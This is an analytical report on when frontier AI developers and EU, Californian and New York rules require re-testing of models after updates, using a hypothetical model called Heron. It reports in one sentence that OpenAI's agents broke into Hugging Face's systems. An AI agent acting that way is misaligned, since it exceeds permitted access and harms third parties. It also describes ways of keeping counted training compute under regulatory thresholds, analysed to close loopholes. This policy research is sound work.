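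In October 2024 Anthropic published a review of its first year under the policy and listed four shortfalls. The best known is that it finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Anthropic said its staff had used the extra time to improve elicitation. It had also replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy without updating the policy, although an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring an update. Some of its evaluations left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one area of risk, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin.

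Anthropic concluded that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk. The three-day delay probably did no harm. The missing margin was more serious because the fourfold interval depended on it. If nobody knows how far a model is from danger, passing one test does not show that it will still be safe at the next. Anthropic admitted that its techniques could not predict the margin with confidence, and said it had relied on observation and rough forecasts instead. Weak elicitation makes the problem worse, since the model may be closer to danger than its score suggests.

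The new version of the policy, published the same day, extended the interval to six months. Anthropic said a shorter deadline led to rushed, lower-quality elicitation. The new version kept the fourfold trigger, and a preliminary assessment would determine whether a model needed a comprehensive one.

Anthropic's argument for the longer interval was reasonable, since a hurried test that misses an ability can be worse than a careful one three months later. But at METR's four-month doubling time, the time horizon of leading models grows 2.8-fold in six months, compared with 1.7-fold in three. An overrun of three days is also weak evidence for doubling a deadline. Anthropic could have kept a short automated test every three months and reserved the six-month interval for the full evaluation.

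SaferAI, a French nonprofit that grades company safety policies, called the 2024 version of Anthropic's policy a step backwards. It mainly objected that Anthropic had replaced measurable commitments with qualitative descriptions, which are harder to hold a company to. Anthropic drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same year, writing that it needed more flexibility in its policies and better tracking of its own compliance.

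### What Anthropic promises now

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on February 24, 2026, and removed both the fourfold trigger and the six-month deadline for testing. Anthropic has revised it several times since. In version 3.4, in effect since July 8, 2026 and the latest known version, Anthropic makes three promises about timing:

- It will publish a Risk Report every three to six months. This covers all the models it offers to the public, and some that it uses only internally.
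- When it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public, it will publish an analysis of the new model's risks.
- It will publish a similar analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models it has already analysed.

These are promises to publish, whereas the earlier ones were promises to test. The two overlap, because a Risk Report must include evaluations of each model it covers. Anthropic also publishes system cards when it releases new models. But a developer can write a report using old test results, and the policy allows Anthropic to analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. A checkpoint with some extra training could therefore appear in the report alongside its predecessor without its own full set of tests.

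The Risk Reports tell readers more than a statement that a model stayed below a threshold. The old trigger would not have covered the loosening of Heron's biology filter in December, but a Risk Report has to describe each model's safeguards, assess how well they work, and discuss noteworthy changes since the previous report. It also has to explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk.

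The main loss is that analysis can be published later. Suppose Heron's company followed this policy and published a Risk Report on July 31. The policy lets a report describe the situation up to 30 days before publication, so this one might cover only models in use on July 1. The next report would be due by January 31. If the company decided that the September checkpoint was not significantly more capable, customers could use it for over four months before the company published any analysis of it. For a model released on July 2, the delay could be almost seven months.

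Comparing a new model with "all models" already analysed leaves another gap. Anthropic could publish an analysis of a powerful model that only vetted organizations may use, then train a public model until it is nearly as capable. Releasing the public model would not require a separate analysis, because the restricted model is still more capable, yet far more people would have access to a dangerous ability. The next Risk Report should address this, but it could come months after the release.

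A system card with the relevant risk analysis also counts as a public analysis, so the card for one update can become the starting point for judging the next. This is harmless if the card contains thorough tests, but if it contains only brief ones, small improvements could accumulate unnoticed, as with Heron's five updates.

### Why Anthropic gave up the old commitments

When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said the rewrite would keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. In the policy itself, it gives a more controversial reason. Anthropic had previously committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now argues that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do alone from what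 it recommends for the whole industry.

This argument is about safeguards and pauses, and it applies less well to testing. Re-evaluating an updated model takes money and perhaps a few weeks, but it does not force a company to stop competing. A better reason for dropping the fourfold trigger is that effective compute is hard to measure for post-training, which now accounts for much of a model's improvement. Anthropic also writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

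Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, told *Time* that the change was understandable and praised the emphasis on transparent reporting. But he worried that giving up fixed tripwires could have a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. This objection applies to model updates. With a fixed threshold such as fourfold, the company has to add up the small increases, even though the number itself is arbitrary.

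In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would like. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded that model's capabilities, a trigger that depended on its own judgement. It kept this promise for Opus 4.6, publishing the report that month.

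Anthropic also appears to be keeping to the new schedule. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for August is well over 70 pages long and lists changes to the policy since the previous report. The misalignment analysis focuses on Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called "Model 2", and a short section covers the company's other models. The next report is due by February 2027.

In November 2026 Anthropic reportedly activated part of its safety policy. The source is Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written article based on the headline and introduction of a *Financial Times* report, so the claim needs confirmation. The trigger was plausibly the threshold for automated AI research. A model can reach that threshold if AI progress runs at twice the expected rate and automation is a likely cause, and METR had just estimated that Anthropic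 was progressing about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. If one of Anthropic's models did cross the threshold, the company must get an outside review of any Risk Report that covers such a model and leaves out important information.

Checking whether Anthropic kept a promise requires knowing which version of its policy applied at the time. The company issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them within four and a half months of 2026. Many of the changes were clarifications, but others weakened a requirement shortly before Anthropic had to meet it. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with the skill and access to steal a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic publishes each version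 with a record of the changes, so outsiders can at least see when it has changed a requirement.

### OpenAI moves from a doubling to a judgement

OpenAI's 2023 trigger, a doubling of effective compute, was the strictest of the three. It lasted until April 2025, when the company replaced its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to track severe risks. The new version has no figure for effective compute and applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks the existing safeguards do not address. OpenAI's examples include new frontier models and small updates that bring unexpectedly large gains. They also include changes in how people can use an existing model, such as opening a fine-tuning service, publishing the weights or adding major features.

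This covers some changes that the doubling rule could miss, such as Heron's code-running tool in October, which could count as a major new feature. But OpenAI has to judge whether an update has a "plausible chance" of crossing a threshold before it knows the test results. A company can only discover an unexpectedly large gain from a small update if it tests small updates.

The 2025 framework also allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections, as *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported. OpenAI said it would do so publicly, and only after confirming that the risks had changed. Like Anthropic's rewrite, this provision makes a company's safeguards depend partly on what its competitors do.

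*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. In October, however, the April 2025 thresholds still applied to GPT-6.1 Terra, a newly released model, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI’s Critical cyber threshold* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) added that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before it moves to external use. These reviews suit a new model on its way to customers, but an update to a model that customers already have needs its own rule.

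### "Will" and "may" in OpenAI's 2026 framework

OpenAI has such a rule in a separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in the European Union and California. It names further post-training as a possible reason to update a model's safety report, which EU rules call a Model Report. The duties to update it apply only to models covered by the EU's AI Act. Small differences in wording determine how much OpenAI has committed itself to:

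| Situation | OpenAI "will" or "may" | Action |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting a model's risks is materially undermined | Will | Complete a risk assessment, then update the Model Report "as appropriate" |
| Six months pass, for its most capable models | Will | Decide whether to update the Model Report |
| OpenAI releases an updated model | May | Run lighter tests |
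| OpenAI has reason to believe a model's risks have materially changed | May | Run lighter tests |
| OpenAI assesses risks or safeguards | May | Ask outside experts for input |

For the first situation, OpenAI gives three examples: a material change in capabilities through further post-training, riskier uses or connections to its other systems, and a serious incident. Heron's September training and October tools both fit this list, and its December filter could also count because the list is not exhaustive.

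OpenAI must do a full assessment if it has reasonable grounds to think that a model's risks are no longer acceptable. The weak point is that the lighter tests that could provide those grounds are optional. Suppose Heron's company used this wording and skipped the tests after its September training. It might have no evidence that Heron had become better at hacking, and could truthfully say that it had no reason to reassess the model. OpenAI could fix this by changing one word, to say that it "will" run lighter tests whenever it releases an updated model.

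OpenAI could answer that having to test every bug fix would waste effort, and that it monitors released models in other ways. It could still define which updates are trivial and require tests for all others.

The six-monthly check is also milder than a six-monthly evaluation. OpenAI promises to decide whether to update the report, and it lists three cases in which it won't consider an update necessary:

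1. The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
2. OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
3. The model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's Code of Practice, which lets a company compare it with another model.

For the first exception, OpenAI sensibly compares the model with its state when the report was last updated, so small changes add up. But the company still needs test results to know that the capabilities have stayed the same.

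The second exception saves work on a model that is about to become less important, but it relies on a release plan that can change. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. If a six-monthly check on an older model had fallen in mid-September, the planned release could have excused OpenAI from updating that model's report, and the model would have remained in use with an outdated one. There is no sign that this happened. A better exception would lapse if the new model did not appear within the month. The old model can also stay in use alongside its successor, as the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol did in Codex.

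This framework goes further than OpenAI's earlier promises in one respect. When the company accepts a model's risks, it records why, including the foreseeable conditions that might invalidate its justification. The same kind of condition voids a claim in a safety case. If OpenAI published these conditions for each model, outsiders would know in advance which updates should lead to new tests.

### Google DeepMind and others

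Google DeepMind made a similar change in February 2025. It dropped both of its original figures and promised instead to test its most powerful models regularly, with an alert threshold low enough to give warning before the next round of tests. It said it "may" test more often if progress sped up.

In September 2025 DeepMind said it would assess the risks of a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company, and assess later versions again if they had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. This is closer to what Heron's customers need than a promise to test "regularly", because it applies to a particular version. However, DeepMind decides what counts as meaningful or material, and the obligation ends once it has released a more capable model, even though the old model can still become more dangerous if its developer gives it better tools.

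Amazon made the promise about "major updates" that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored at 0%. The promise is better than a six-month interval in one way, because it requires the test before the update. A useful promise would combine this requirement with NAVER's two numbers.

### Missing reports and earlier checkpoints

Outsiders usually learn about a company's tests from its publications. A missing system card may mean that the company did not test the model, or that it did but did not publish the results. Most of the lapses on record are ambiguous in this way. Anthropic's late evaluation in 2024 is an exception, because the company itself disclosed when it finished it.

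In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, and that it often ran those tests on earlier checkpoints than the ones it released. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff told the newspaper that it was bad practice to release a different model from the one the company had evaluated. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints it tested were "basically identical" to the released models, and that automation had made its testing more efficient.

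OpenAI may well have been right about most of those checkpoints, since the final days of post-training often adjust tone or fix small faults. But it did not publish a comparison that would let others judge, and AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview suggest that two checkpoints of one model can differ in important ways. The practice did not necessarily break OpenAI's promise at the time, because the last stage of training would rarely double a model's effective compute. A company could therefore keep to the twofold rule and still release a checkpoint it had never fully tested.

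A few days after that report, on April 14, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to programmers without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and would not get a separate card. When OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT in May, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, argued that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and was less intelligent than o3, which the company had already assessed. OpenAI also launched a public page of safety scores, including GPT-4.1's.

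Heidecke's argument is reasonable for dangerous abilities. If o3 is better at biology and has adequate safeguards, a weaker model with the same safeguards probably adds little risk. The argument is less convincing for behaviour, because a weaker model may refuse harmful requests less reliably. Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher, reported soon afterwards that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers more often than GPT-4o after both had been fine-tuned on insecure code. Because of the fine-tuning, this result does not show how GPT-4.1 behaved for ordinary users, but it does show that a model behind the frontier can raise a safety question that earlier tests have not answered.

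In its voluntary commitments at the White House in 2023, OpenAI agreed to publish reports on significant new "frontier" models, meaning those more powerful than the best available. GPT-4.1 did not meet that definition, so OpenAI did not break this commitment by releasing it without a report. Companies can release many other updates without reports for the same reason.

Critics have made a similar complaint about GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, the most powerful versions of those models, which use more computation per answer. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, but it does not cover GPT-5.4 Pro. Critics likewise say that OpenAI's published tests for GPT-5.2 covered the less powerful versions but not Pro.

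OpenAI had explained a comparable omission in August 2025. GPT-5 Pro was the ordinary reasoning model with more computation running in parallel, so the company considered the ordinary model's safety results a strong proxy and did not repeat the tests. This argument is plausible for refusals, because the weights are the same, but weak for dangerous capabilities. Customers pay for a Pro version because it solves problems that the ordinary one cannot, and some of those problems could be in biology or hacking. OpenAI should test Pro versions for dangerous capabilities at full effort, as it did with its August 2026 models, or publish a small test showing that the extra computation makes no difference to those capabilities.

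Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and soon opened it to free users, but did not publish a model card, its equivalent of a system card, until mid-April. Google had said that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish documentation when the model became generally available. A company should publish a safety report when it offers a model to the public, even if it calls the release experimental, because the label matters little to someone using the model.

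### The re-evaluations OpenAI has published

The record also contains updates that companies did test again and describe in public. OpenAI provides the most examples, partly because it publishes an addendum, a supplement to an existing system card, for many of its updates. These supplements vary in how much testing they report:

| Model or update | Tests that OpenAI reported | Effect on the risk rating |
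|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, November 2025 | Jailbreaks and harmful requests with images, among others | High rating in biology and chemistry carried over |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, August 2026 | Refusals, jailbreaks, mental health, accuracy and dangerous capabilities | None |
| GPT-6 Astra, before its release in September 2026 | Further tests of hacking ability | Raised to Critical |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, October 2026 | Hidden instructions, mistakes, and staying within a task | Critical, with Astra's protections |

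OpenAI continued to treat GPT-5.1 as High risk in biology and chemistry, as it had GPT-5. Carrying over the rating is cautious in one sense, since the strong safeguards stay in place, but a model already rated High can still improve until it reaches Critical, the next level. Repeated tests in a different area showed that the reasoning version had become worse at handling images connected with self-harm, and OpenAI said it was working on improvements.

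OpenAI tested the August 2026 update much more fully. It repeated four biology tests for its High threshold, and both Sol and Luna exceeded the company's warning level on three of them. OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat either model as Critical, because neither exceeded the warning level on either of two harder tests of biological design. The card's overview lists three such tests, so readers have to work out which one the company left out. OpenAI also introduced tests of how the models treat users under 18, and found that Sol handled requests for gore and disallowed sexual content worse than its predecessor did. It added a filter to keep graphic erotic material from reaching users.

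OpenAI tested the new version, found some regressions, and adjusted a safeguard, which is close to what a good trigger should produce. However, because it compared the August models' refusals with those of GPT-5.5 Instant, the results show how the product changed for ChatGPT users but not what effect the training between the July and August versions of GPT-5.6 had.

Astra is the clearest case of a second evaluation changing a company's conclusion. OpenAI first announced that the model might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. After more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported on September 1 that the model had reached it. OpenAI says that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company therefore required stronger safeguards for the release. The late discovery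 did not harm customers because they did not yet have the model.

On September 22, 2026, OpenAI revised Astra's health scores because it had set up the earlier evaluation incorrectly. The same day, it added an appendix on two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to Astra's system card. It recorded both changes with their dates, which is good practice. Because the card has changed, anyone who cites it should give the date of the version they read.

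In October OpenAI issued several more supplements: a joint update for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, another for Luna dated October 29, and an addendum to Astra's card for GPT-6.1 Terra. Terra is the most interesting of these models because it offers Critical-level hacking ability at a lower price. According to Help Net Security, it costs a tenth as much per token as Astra, and OpenAI made it available to programmers and to all paying users on several ChatGPT plans.

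OpenAI reported that in its tests Terra was good at resisting prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. Terra was also more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within the limits of its task and admit when it was stuck. On a set of prompts designed to cause errors, Terra's error rate at low reasoning effort was 16.7%, down from 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra. At maximum effort, Terra's error rate was 4.3%.

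None of these figures measures how well Astra's protections work with Terra. OpenAI sensibly kept those protections, but a filter tested with one model can perform differently with another, which may word its answers differently or be vulnerable to different jailbreaks. Terra's low price also lets an attacker afford many more attempts. So the most important test to repeat for Terra is a determined attempt to bypass its safeguards.

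An addendum does not by itself show how much a company has re-tested. OpenAI carried over a major rating in the GPT-5.1 addendum, but repeated the capability tests behind that rating for the August 2026 card. It could make this clear by starting every addendum with a short table listing the checkpoint, the tests it repeated, and the ratings it carried over from an earlier version.

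## What does the law require when an evaluated model changes?

The European Union has detailed rules for AI models that change after evaluation. They are based on the AI Act, which requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of the most capable general-purpose models, including the risk that a model helps people make biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. California and New York have passed narrower laws, which mostly require companies to publish information. None of these laws has a numerical trigger, such as a fourfold rise in effective compute, for when a developer must retest its model.

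### When the EU Code calls for a new assessment

The AI Act gives few details about updates. The *Safety & Security Chapter* adds many. It is part of a voluntary Code of Practice that independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. A company that signs the chapter promises frequent light tests and occasional full assessments.

The light tests, which can be automated, take place at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. The company chooses these points and can base them on time, training computation, stages of development, who has access to the model, computation per answer or the tools the model can use. It must justify its choice in its safety framework and give the framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

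In a full assessment, the company identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. The company can reuse earlier work that still applies. The Code suggests that evaluators need at least 20 business days for most tests, but some evaluators told Axios they were getting only days.

A company must complete a full assessment before it first puts a model on the market. It then explains to the AI Office, in a Model Report, why it considers the risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that explanation. If the company later has reasonable grounds to believe that the explanation has been "materially undermined", it must do another full assessment and update the report.

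The Code's examples of such grounds include further post-training, which Heron's company did in September, and new tools and more computation per answer, which it added in October. Looser filters are not among the examples, but the list is not exhaustive. If the company's report had called Heron's biology risk acceptable because of the filter, loosening it in December would have undermined that explanation. A serious incident or a better testing method can also require an update to the report, even if the company has not changed the model.

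The deadline depends on what has happened:

| Event | What a company that signed the Code must do |
|---|---|
| It deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines the report | Finish the full assessment and the updated report before customers get the change |
| Something else undermines the report, such as an incident | Update the report "within a reasonable amount of time" |
| Six months pass, for one of its most capable models | Send the AI Office an updated report, unless an exception applies |
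| It approves an updated report | Give the AI Office access within five business days |

The company can delay a report by up to 15 business days if the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith. The company must still promptly send an interim report with its reasons for accepting the risks.

The rule for deliberate changes is the most useful because it requires the assessment before release, but the word "materially" weakens it. The Code requires a safety margin for later gains in ability and for abilities the testers failed to bring out. If Heron's September checkpoint is better at hacking but still within that margin, the company could argue that its original explanation holds, which would be reasonable if the company had measured the gain.

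The light tests are therefore important. The Code requires signatories to run them, whereas OpenAI's own framework says only that the company "may" run them after an update. But a company could choose trigger points that miss important changes, for example by basing them only on training computation.

### The six-monthly report and its exceptions

The six-monthly report must contain the results of a full assessment. A company doesn't have to send one if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the current model's capabilities, tendencies and tools "have not changed". Read literally, the second exemption is stricter than OpenAI's version, which excuses a model whose capabilities have not *materially* changed. Even if Heron's September gain stayed within the safety margin, the company would owe the AI Office a new report by January, six months after the release.

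The remaining exception is for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Normally the reference model must have passed a full assessment, but one that was on the market before the Commission published the Code can also qualify. A company can use the exception for a particular risk if:

1. It does not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause that kind of harm.
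2. The new model scores no higher on short tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
3. The company knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that it could expect to raise the risk materially.

A model that qualifies needs no independent outside evaluation for that risk. If it qualifies for every systemic risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly report.

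The exception is a sensible way to avoid repeating work on a cheaper or weaker version of a tested model. But it relies on short tests, which can miss the ability to carry out long tasks. If Heron's hacking score rose by more than a minor amount after the September training, the company could not use the exception for hacking, though it might still use it for biology.

If the reference model turns out to be less safe than the company thought, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. Six months is a long time for a model to stay in use without a valid comparison.

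### What "voluntary" means now

The AI Act applies to companies even if they refuse to sign the Code. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), if a company signs, the Commission will mainly check whether it follows the Code. A company that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements, for example by comparing its own measures with the Code's. It can also expect more requests for information, including about changes to its models.

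The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, and require a company to add safeguards or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Suppose Heron's company signs the Code and then skips a full assessment that the Code requires. The Code itself imposes no fine, but the company loses its simplest way to prove that it met the Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risk. The Commission can also reduce a fine if a company has kept its commitments under the Code, so breaking one could lead to a larger fine.

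The Commission's guidelines are not binding. The Commission will base its enforcement on them, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means. A company could therefore challenge the Commission's view of which updates require a new assessment.

### Does an update create a new model?

According to the European Commission, a model's life begins with its large pretraining run, and it remains the same model whatever the same company does to it afterwards, before or after release. The law firm Orrick, in *EU Commission* (2025), interprets this to mean that later training by the original provider "never" creates a new model.

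This mostly helps safety. The company must keep assessing and reducing Heron's systemic risks for as long as Heron exists, so it cannot argue that its duties ended with the June checkpoint. The guidelines suggest combining continuous measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before important decisions.

Companies have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2, 2025 into line with the Act. Under the same definition, the Commission applies this extension to a model's whole life, so a company that released a model in July 2025 and has improved it greatly since would still have until August 2027 to comply. It would lose the extra time only by starting again with a new pretraining run.

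The rule is different when another company modifies the model. The Commission considers that company the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. One indication of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the computation that trained the original. If the original model posed systemic risk, the new provider must notify the Commission and assess and reduce that risk.

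One third is a very high threshold, given the large gains Davidson and colleagues found from fine-tuning with less than 1% of the original computation. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach it. It set the threshold high partly to avoid burdening the many firms that make small adaptations, and partly because it thinks the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. But a much smaller modification can also have effects the original provider did not foresee.

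The one-third figure is only indicative, so the European Commission could in principle act against a modification that used little compute but greatly increased the risk. However, the Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies become providers "specifically" when they exceed that figure, so a company that stayed below it would have good reason to think itself exempt.

The threshold also depends on what the second company knows. Suppose Heron's original training used 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The threshold is normally a third of that, or about 6.7 × 10²⁵. If the second company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for a model with systemic risk falls to a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, which is 20 times lower. A company that used 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune Heron would therefore become a provider only if it could not find out or estimate the original figure.

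### California and New York require a report

California's SB 53 became law on September 29, 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers "frontier models", those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. According to Mayer Brown (2025), a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one.

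In the report, all frontier developers must publish basic information such as the model's intended uses, languages and release date, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework that explains how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a report. The law does not define "substantially modified", so the company sets its own trigger, as it did under the voluntary policies. But the state can penalize a large developer for breaking its own framework. A company could more easily dispute a violation if it had promised a new report after "significant" changes than if it had promised one whenever a hacking score rose by 10 points.

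Earlier drafts would have let California's Attorney General make rules about some of the law's definitions. Under the final version, the state's Department of Technology only recommends changes to the Legislature, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. The department's review, due by January 1, 2027, covers terms such as "frontier model" but not "substantially modified". Until the Legislature defines that phrase, its meaning depends on companies' frameworks and any court case the Attorney General brings.

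SB 53 also requires less of companies after an update than the EU Code does. It requires a report but does not prescribe new tests, though the company's own framework may require them. A large developer with no relevant assessment would have little to summarize in its report, but it might be able to summarize tests of an earlier checkpoint if it did not mislead readers about what it had tested.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. Like California's law, it relies on frameworks and disclosures that companies write themselves, which leaves room for argument about updates. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

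### One update under each law

Suppose Heron's company spends three months on reinforcement learning. The training doubles Heron's score on a hacking test but uses only 10²⁵ operations, or 5% of the original 2 × 10²⁶.

| Law and company | Does the update create a duty? | What the company must do | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, where Heron's own developer has signed the Code | Yes, if the gain undermines the Model Report | Complete a full assessment and update the report before release | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the AI Act |
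| EU, where another company did the training and knows Heron's original figure | Probably not, since 5% is below one third | Nothing as a provider of the model | None for failing to act as a provider |
| California | Only if the update makes Heron "substantially modified" | Publish a transparency report by the time of release | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | Probably on similar grounds to California | Publish similar information | $1 million, then $3 million |

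In the EU, what the law requires depends on why the company had judged Heron's risk acceptable. A doubled hacking score undermines that judgment if it relied on Heron being poor at hacking, but the reasoning might still hold if it relied on safeguards designed for a much more capable model. In that case, the company would owe the AI Office a new report at the next six-monthly deadline, when customers could have been using the update for months.

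If another company did the same training, perhaps nobody would have to reassess Heron. That company would probably not be a provider, and Heron's original developer might not know about the training. The developer has to monitor how people use its model, but it can easily miss a private copy of published weights.

In California, Heron's company could call the modification small because of the 5%, while the Attorney General could call it substantial because the score doubled. The score is the better measure because the law is meant to reveal catastrophic risk, and an improvement that takes little computation is no less dangerous. A company could remove the doubt by including a capability measure in its framework.

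The penalties also differ. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, 3% is $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for one violation. In the earlier worked example, a company that knew its upgrade was dangerous was $8.5 million better off skipping the test, so a $1 million penalty would not deter it even if detection were certain. Bad publicity might deter it, but only if outsiders learned that the model had changed.

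### How rules based on computation miss changes

The EU and California both use training computation to decide which models their strictest rules cover. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes several ways to make a model more capable while keeping the counted computation low. The paper mainly discusses the AI Act and a US executive order that President Trump later revoked, but the techniques matter for any similar rule.

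| Technique | Estimated effect | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Can add abilities to a model below the threshold | Count it once it exceeds 15% of the original training computation |
| Distillation and other reuse of older models | Up to about 10 times less training computation | Lower the threshold tenfold, or cover every model whose "teacher" exceeds it |
| Expansion, which adds untrained parameters to a trained model | 20% to 76% less training computation | Lower the threshold by half or more |
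| More computation per answer | Using 100 to 1,000 times more can replace a 100-fold increase in training computation | Add the equivalent training computation to the total |

The 15% figure comes from a formula for how a model's error falls as training computation increases. Pistillo and Villalobos treat a 2% fall in error as the smallest improvement that researchers can reliably detect. If error is proportional to C^(−0.15), where C is training computation, reaching 98% of the original error requires 0.98^(−1/0.15), or about 1.144 times as much computation, an increase of 14.4% that they round up to 15%. They would add separate rounds of fine-tuning together, so a company could not avoid the rule by splitting one large round into several small ones.

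This remedy would not catch the example above, because 5% is well below 15%. The formula describes a model's general error in predicting text, but a narrow skill such as hacking can improve much faster. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that fine-tuning with 0.1% to 1% of the original computation has sometimes improved performance drastically. They chose a higher threshold so that regulators would not have to track the huge number of ordinary fine-tuned models. This is a fair reason to exempt small companies, but it only weakly justifies exempting a leading developer that updates its own model.

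Distillation, which trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", is a larger gap. Microsoft's Orca, for example, learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4 using about a tenth of the computation used to train ChatGPT. With another form of reuse, a student can overtake its teachers. In one experiment, an AI agent that learned from expert agents needed about a tenth of the steps to match one trained from scratch, and its final performance was 42% better.

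A company could train a teacher model with 10²⁶ operations, keep it private, and sell a student model that learns from it and whose own training used 5 × 10²⁴. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, so the student falls below the threshold. Under the European Commission's guidelines, companies need not count the computation used to train the teacher. They must count the computation the teacher uses to write private training data, but this may be far less than the computation used to train the teacher.

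Both remedies for distillation would cover this student, because its teacher exceeds the threshold and the student itself exceeds the lowered threshold of 10²⁴. Covering students of large teachers seems better, because the lowered threshold depends on the tenfold saving, a rough figure from a handful of experiments, while a developer knows which model it used as a teacher. But a student may learn only a harmless skill, such as summarizing invoices, so the rule would need an exception for narrow models. Even without either remedy, the Commission can designate a dangerous student as posing systemic risk on the basis of its capabilities.

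The remedy for longer reasoning is the hardest to apply. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ operations normally uses 10¹¹ per answer. If its developer lets it use 10¹⁴, a thousand times as many, this remedy would treat its training as 100 times larger, or 10²⁶. But the benefit varies greatly between tasks, and users can often choose how long a model works on a question, so a regulator would have to decide which setting to count. It would be simpler to test the model at the highest setting the developer offers.

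These remedies would bring more models under the law, but they would not make a company retest a model the law already covers, since a model can cross the threshold only once. A computation trigger for updates would have to count the computation used since the last full evaluation and set the limit far below 15%. The EU Code's list of changes works better because it also covers new tools and longer reasoning.

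### Approving changes in advance

Requiring a new assessment for every change can discourage a company from fixing faults. Regulators of medical devices faced this problem with software that improves as it learns from new data. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without applying to the FDA again.

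The FDA's guidance asks for three things in a plan:

- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make;
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, including the results that count as a pass;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks.

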